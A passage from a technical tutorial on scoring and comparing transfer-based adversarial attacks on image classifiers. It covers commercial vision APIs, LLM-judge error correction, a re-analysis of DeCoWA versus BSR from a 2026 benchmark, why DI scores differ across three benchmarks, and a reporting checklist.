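The evaluator cannot check any of this with a commercial service, because the company does not publish the model's training data or pre-processing and may change either without notice. The service also returns its own labels, often several at once, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as an error.

On Google Cloud Vision, Zhao and colleagues counted any change of the top label as a success. PGD scored 55% on 100 images, compared with 43.6% on Inception-v3 and 21.2% on ViT. Some of the changes on Google's service may have been from one correct label to another, so the higher score doesn't show that its model is easier to fool. For example, if any disturbance as large as PGD's changed the top label on 40% of images, and PGD fooled the service on a quarter of the rest, the score would be 40% + 15% = 55%. A high rate of harmless label changes could also explain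 why Zhao and colleagues found the service's scores relatively stable from one attack to the next. Sending each clean image with random noise of the same size added would measure that rate.

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, used a stricter rule when they tested Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Aliyun (Alibaba Cloud). For each of ten ImageNet classes, they read every label a service returned for the clean images and listed the relevant ones. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold, which they set at 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for the other two, because those often gave low scores. An adversarial image counted as misclassified only if the service returned no listed label above the threshold.

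One of their examples shows how the two rules differ. AWS labelled a baseball "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). If an attack lowered "Sports" to 80% and left the others alone, "Sphere" would become the top label. Zhao and colleagues' rule would count this as a success, but Mao and colleagues' would not, because "Baseball" is still among the labels. The stricter rule also has a weakness, because it counts a correct label as lost when its confidence slips from 51% to 49%.

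Mao and colleagues combined nine attacks with different surrogates and training methods to produce 180 settings, each applied to the same 200 images. The table gives each service's average error rate for the ResNet surrogates. "Matched" means the service gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. The last column shows the result of randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, redrawing the noise until it fooled the surrogate or the number of attempts reached 1,000.

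| Service | Misclassified | Matched | Misclassified with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

On all four services, the random noise caused more errors than the average attack. Mao and colleagues conclude that transfer depends far more on the perturbation's L2 norm than on its L∞ norm, and report a correlation above 0.8 between the L2 norm and misclassification. But the noise changes every pixel value by about 25 levels, which may damage the image enough to cause errors by itself. The correlation also means that their ranking of attacks is largely a ranking by perturbation size, with DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner near the bottom because they keep the change small.

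Their other main finding was that single-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones. FGSM's misclassification rate was 7 points higher than PGD's. However, the attack code came from DEEPSEC, whose iterative attacks Carlini had found to perform well below their known strength. The nine attacks were also old by 2022 and did not include MI-FGSM, an iterative attack that transfers better than FGSM.

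The choice of surrogate mattered surprisingly little. Differences between the services accounted for about 65% of the variation in misclassification rates, and differences between attacks for another 24%. Pretraining and changes to the surrogate's training data accounted for only about 1%. Images made with pretrained surrogates caused an error of any kind 1.8 points less often but produced a match 2.0 points more often. No architecture family was best throughout, and deeper ResNets did no better than shallow ones on object labels.

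Mao and colleagues treat the matched results as evidence against the view that targeted attacks almost never transfer. But their surrogates had only ten classes, which probably made a match easier than it would be among ImageNet's 1,000. They also warn against using the rates to compare the services' security, because the label lists and thresholds were chosen by hand for a few classes.

Anyone running a test today should record the date, the file format and the image size, and keep the full responses so that others can apply a different rule. They should also send the clean images during the same period, in case the service has changed. Image size matters because, as Mao and colleagues note, these services are meant for high-resolution photographs and may give meaningless answers for tiny images.

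### Models that answer in words

Some models take an image and a question and reply in sentences, so there may be no label to compare. If a photograph shows a beagle on a lawn, the replies "a dog", "a hound on a lawn" and "an animal outdoors" are all true, and a person or another program has to decide which count as correct.

The evaluator can avoid some of this by asking the model to choose from a fixed list. The score then depends on the list, because a beagle is easier to confuse with another hound than with a lorry. For open answers, the evaluator needs a rule, written in advance, for whether vague replies and refusals count as successes. The evaluator should use the same question and model settings for every attack. If the model chooses words at random, the evaluator should ask about each clean image several times to see how often the verdict changes without an attack.

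Evaluators with thousands of replies may use a second language model as the judge, which adds its own errors. Let $s$ be the true success rate, $a$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $b$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is

$$p = s\,a + (1 - s)\,b .$$

With $s$ = 30%, $a$ = 90% and $b$ = 10%, the success rate measured with the judge is 34%. If the judge's error rates are the same for every attack, they shrink the measured differences between attacks but don't change the attacks' ranking.

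The judge's errors can reverse the ranking of two attacks when the victim's replies to one of them are harder to assess. Suppose attack A truly succeeds on 40% of images and attack B on 35%, and the judge correctly labels 90% of each attack's successes. If it also labels 5% of A's failures as successes but 20% of B's, perhaps because B often produces vague replies, the measured success rates are 39% for A and 44.5% for B.

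To estimate these errors, people can label a random sample of replies from each attack without knowing which attack produced them. The evaluator can then solve the formula for $s$:

$$s = \frac{p - b}{a - b} .$$

The correction has a margin of error too. If the judge wrongly accepts 10 of 100 failures in the sample, $b$ has a standard error of 3 points. In the first example, that alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 2.6 points, more than the 1.9 points from testing 1,000 images.

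## Checking a published comparison: a worked example

A reader can often re-score a published comparison from its printed figures without running any attacks. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows this because it reports every attack's success rate on every model. Two of its input-transformation attacks, DeCoWA and BSR, have almost the same average success rate overall, and which one scores higher depends on the models included in the average.

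DeCoWA (deformation-constrained warping attack) bends the image with elastic distortions. BSR (block shuffle and rotation) cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. Both attacks use these altered copies only to compute gradients, so the final adversarial image is neither warped nor shuffled. Under the benchmark's default settings, both build on MI-FGSM and take ten steps on a ResNet-50 surrogate, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

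### Re-scoring DeCoWA and BSR

The table gives the printed success rates, with the five defences reduced to their average.

| Model | DeCoWA | BSR | DeCoWA's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 92.6% | 99.0% | −6.4 |
| VGG-16 | 98.7% | 96.8% | +1.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 97.7% | 95.6% | +2.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 94.2% | 90.8% | +3.4 |
| ViT | 59.8% | 54.3% | +5.5 |
| PiT | 63.9% | 79.9% | −16.0 |
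| Visformer | 82.6% | 89.3% | −6.7 |
| Swin | 75.6% | 84.7% | −9.1 |
| Five defences (average) | 60.5% | 54.3% | +6.2 |
| Published average of all 13 models | 74.4% | 74.0% | +0.4 |

The 13 rates add up to 967.6 for DeCoWA and 961.8 for BSR. Splitting the difference into the surrogate, the seven unprotected victims and the five defences, in that order, gives

$$\frac{967.6 - 961.8}{13} = \frac{-6.4 - 18.9 + 31.1}{13} \approx 0.4 .$$

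DeCoWA is behind on the surrogate and on the unprotected victims taken together, so its overall lead comes entirely from the defences. With 1,000 images and 13 models, that lead is 58 extra successes out of 13,000 attempts.

Separate averages answer more useful questions.

| Models | DeCoWA | BSR | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven unprotected victims | 572.5/7 = 81.8% | 591.4/7 = 84.5% | Which attack transfers better to this mix of unprotected models? |
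| Three convolutional victims | 290.6/3 = 96.9% | 283.2/3 = 94.4% | Which is better if the victim is a convolutional network? |
| Four transformer-type victims | 281.9/4 = 70.5% | 308.2/4 = 77.1% | Which is better if the victim has transformer components? |
| ViT, the hardest unprotected victim | 59.8% | 54.3% | Which has the better worst case among these victims? |
| Five defences | 302.5/5 = 60.5% | 271.4/5 = 54.3% | Which is better against these defences? |
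| ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 99.0% | Which more often fools the model it was built on? |

The published average would suit an attacker who is equally likely to face any of the 13 models, including the surrogate, but a transfer attacker targets models other than the surrogate.

BSR's 2.7-point lead over DeCoWA on the seven unprotected victims depends on the mix of models. If the two family averages are reweighted, BSR leads whenever the transformer-type models get more than about 27% of the weight. The plain average gives them four-sevenths, or 57%. Most of the lead comes from PiT. Without it, BSR averages 85.3% and DeCoWA 84.8%. DeCoWA would be ahead if the comparison counted wins instead of averaging rates, because it does better on four of the seven victims.

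Changing the score formula could also reverse the result. The fooling rate is calculated only over the images that fooled the surrogate, 926 for DeCoWA and 990 for BSR. DeCoWA fooled Swin on 756 of the 1,000 images, so between 682 and 756 of its 926 images also fooled Swin. The same calculation for all seven victims gives an average fooling rate of 80.3% to 86.3% for DeCoWA and 84.3% to 85.3% for BSR. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the table which attack has the higher average fooling rate.

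### Could the differences be due to chance?

Wang and colleagues report no confidence intervals or image-by-image results, but the printed rates limit how often the attacks could have disagreed. On ViT, DeCoWA failed on 402 images and BSR on 457. The attacks therefore disagreed on at most 859 images, which would happen if every image fell to at least one of them. DeCoWA's lead is 55 images, so McNemar's paired test gives at least

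$$\chi^2 = \frac{55^2}{859} \approx 3.5 ,$$

or p ≈ 0.06 in the worst case. If the two attacks tended to fail on the same images, which is likely, the evidence would be stronger. The same worst-case calculation gives p-values of about 0.01 or less on each of the other six victims. The differences on individual victims are therefore unlikely to come only from the choice of images.

The uncertainty about other victims is much greater. BSR's lead ranges from −5.5 points on ViT to +16.0 on PiT, with a standard deviation of about 8 points across the seven models. If these models were a random sample of unprotected models, the 95% interval for BSR's average lead would be roughly −4.7 to +10.1 points. They are not, and their related designs weaken the evidence further. The table therefore supports the claim that BSR does better on PiT, Visformer and Swin, but not that it transfers better to unprotected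 models in general.

### One attack in three benchmarks

Comparing rates across papers is harder because the settings change along with the models. Three benchmarks tested DI, an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image, at 16/255 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as a victim. Its success rate was 43.5% in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, 57.1% in Wang and colleagues' and 69.8% in Zhao and colleagues'.

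| Setting | Yu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Fooling rate | Success over all images | Success over all images |
| Images | 5,000 that all seven surrogates label correctly | 1,000, with no stated selection by clean accuracy | 5,000 that four convolutional networks label correctly |
| Steps | 40 for PGD; DI's number is not in the main text | 10 | 50 |
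| Momentum in DI | Not stated in the main text | Yes | No |
| Copies per step | Not stated in the main text | Not stated in the paper | 5 |
| Resizing in DI | Not stated in the main text | Not stated in the paper | Up to 1.1 times the original size, with a probability of 0.7 |
| Input size for Inception-v3 | 299 × 299 | 224 × 224 | 299 × 299 for clean images; no pre-processing of adversarial ones |

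The results for simpler attacks help narrow down the causes. The next table gives their success rates on Inception-v3.

| Attack | Yu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack (PGD or I-FGSM) | 12.2% | 17.7% | 43.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 27.6% | 37.4% | 55.8% |
| DI | 43.5% | 57.1% | 69.8% |

The benchmarks rank in the same order for all three attacks. The gap between the lowest and highest is 31 points for the plain attack and 26 for DI, so differences in how the teams set up DI cannot fully explain the gaps.

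Several other differences can be ruled out as the main cause:

- **The score formula.** DI fooled the surrogate on every image in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, so its fooling rate equals its success rate over all images.
- **Sampling error.** The gaps between neighbouring DI scores are 13.6 and 12.7 points, each more than seven standard errors.
- **Natural errors.** Only the benchmark by Wang and colleagues may include clean images that Inception-v3 mislabels. To bring its DI score down to 43.5%, the natural error rate would have to be about 24%. But I-FGSM leaves the model with an error rate of only 17.7%, so the natural rate could be that high only if the attack had corrected many of the model's mistakes. Removing natural errors would also widen the gap to the 69.8%.
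- **The number of steps and copies.** MI-FGSM took ten steps in both of the higher-scoring benchmarks and does not average over transformed copies. Its scores still differ by 18.4 points, more than DI's.
- **The input size.** DenseNet-121 takes images of the same size as ResNet-50, so enlarging or shrinking the image is not an issue. PGD's success rate on it still differs greatly, at 49.0% for Yu and colleagues and 79.6% for Zhao and colleagues.

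These checks show that no single difference is a complete explanation, but several could still contribute. Input size may matter, especially on Inception-v3, and using five copies probably helped DI in the highest-scoring benchmark. If Yu and colleagues ran DI without momentum, that could account for much of the difference between the two lower DI scores. In their results, adding momentum to the plain attack raised its success rate on Inception-v3 by 15 points.

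The surrogate's weights are a plausible common cause, because a ResNet-50 with different weights would change the results for every attack and every victim. The three papers' lists of models give the architecture but not the set of weights. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer of torchvision's two sets, so an evaluator who follows that advice may be using a different surrogate from an older study. The victims' weights may differ too.

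The choice of images is another possible cause. Yu and colleagues kept only images that four convolutional networks and three transformers all labelled correctly. These images may be easier to classify and harder to attack. The published results are not enough to separate this effect from that of the weights or of differences in step size.

The evaluator could start with a small experiment on PGD, which needs no copies or random resizing. Testing every combination of two sets of ResNet-50 weights, two image selections and two input sizes for Inception-v3 would take eight runs. If changing only the surrogate's weights moved PGD's success rate from about 12% to about 44%, the evaluator would have found the main cause. Otherwise, the eight results would show whether the other two settings matter, separately or together. The evaluator could then add DI's momentum and copies one at a time.

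Until someone does this, the three DI scores should not appear in the same ranking as other attacks' scores. Zhao and colleagues report a higher rate at half the budget (46.4% at 8/255) than Yu and colleagues do at 16/255. Taking DI's score from one paper and a new attack's score from another could make the new attack look better or worse by more than 20 points.

Comparisons within each benchmark are more reliable. DI improves on its base attack in all three. It beats the plain attack by 31 points in the lowest-scoring benchmark and by 26 in the highest-scoring one. DI includes momentum in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, so the fair comparison there is with MI-FGSM, which it beats by 20 points.

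### What the 2026 table leaves open

The comparison between DeCoWA and BSR also depends on choices that Wang and colleagues kept fixed or did not report. Of these, the amount of computation matters most for judging the methods. Both attacks use ten steps, but the paper specifies the number of input copies only in its code, so one attack may compute more gradients per step. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, DI gained 11 points from extra copies, about four times BSR's average lead over DeCoWA.

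The benchmark builds all its input-transformation attacks on one surrogate, ResNet-50, and uses ViT as a surrogate only for attacks designed for transformers. It therefore does not show whether BSR would keep its lead on PiT and Swin if both attacks started from ViT. *TransferBench*, a framework for testing attacks that use several surrogates and a few queries to the victim, argues that earlier evaluations were overly optimistic, partly because they did not consider how the choice of surrogates affects transfer.

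The single budget of 16/255 leaves little room for differences between attacks on convolutional victims. On VGG-16, for example, DeCoWA fails on 13 images and BSR on 32. A smaller budget would lower both scores and could widen, close or reverse the gap. The paper does not report how much of the budget each attack uses or how visible the perturbations are.

The targeted results of Wang and colleagues, from runs of 300 steps, show how much a change of goal can matter.

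| Average success | Untargeted: DeCoWA | Untargeted: BSR | Targeted: DeCoWA | Targeted: BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional victims | 96.9% | 94.4% | 19.2% | 22.7% |
| Four transformer-type victims | 70.5% | 77.1% | 30.9% | 30.1% |
| All seven | 81.8% | 84.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |

BSR leads on the seven victims combined for both goals, but the ranking within each model family reverses between goals. In the targeted test, BSR is ahead on convolutional networks and DeCoWA is slightly ahead on transformer-type models. A claim that DeCoWA is the better attack on convolutional networks therefore needs to specify an untargeted goal. The number of steps also differed between the two tests and may have contributed to the reversal.

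Neither attack is the strongest in its category. OPS, which combines transformations with random perturbations, averages 96.5% on the seven unprotected victims in the untargeted test. Re-scoring also changes which input-transformation attacks are in the top five. STM, which mixes the image with a restyled version of itself, ranks fifth on the published average. On the unprotected victims alone, SIA, which transforms each block of the image separately, ranks fifth with 81.0%, compared with 79.3% for STM.

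### A checklist for writing or reviewing a comparison

1. **Average only the models that the claim covers.** DeCoWA leads BSR in the published average only because that average includes defences.

2. **State the score formula and each victim's clean accuracy.** In the invented example of attacks A and B, B fooled the victim on more images, but A had the higher fooling rate.

3. **Report every victim and each family separately.** In the plain average, LinBP led SGM only because of four converted spiking networks.

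4. **Identify the weights, software and image processing.** Two libraries with different defaults gave success rates 17 points apart for MI-FGSM.

5. **Match the computation, or report the difference.** VT's lead over DI disappeared once both used 20 copies.

6. **Test at least two budgets and measure the actual change.** CDA beat DI at 16/255 and lost to it at 8/255.

7. **Use more than one surrogate and a strong baseline.** NAA beat FIA on average but not on the ResNet-50 surrogate, and FIA helped plain I-FGSM but weakened a stronger combined attack.

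8. **Keep the final victims out of tuning.** The best of many equally strong versions of an attack can look stronger than a rival tested once.

9. **Publish the result for each image and use a paired test.** The same 2-point lead can be good evidence of a difference or almost none, depending on how often the attacks disagree.

10. **Test the saved images and check the code against known results.** Rounding undid most successes of one Carlini–Wagner implementation, and DEEPSEC's FGSM had less than half the success rate of Carlini's own version.

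11. **Rerun the baseline instead of copying its score.** DI's three published scores on Inception-v3 span 26 points.
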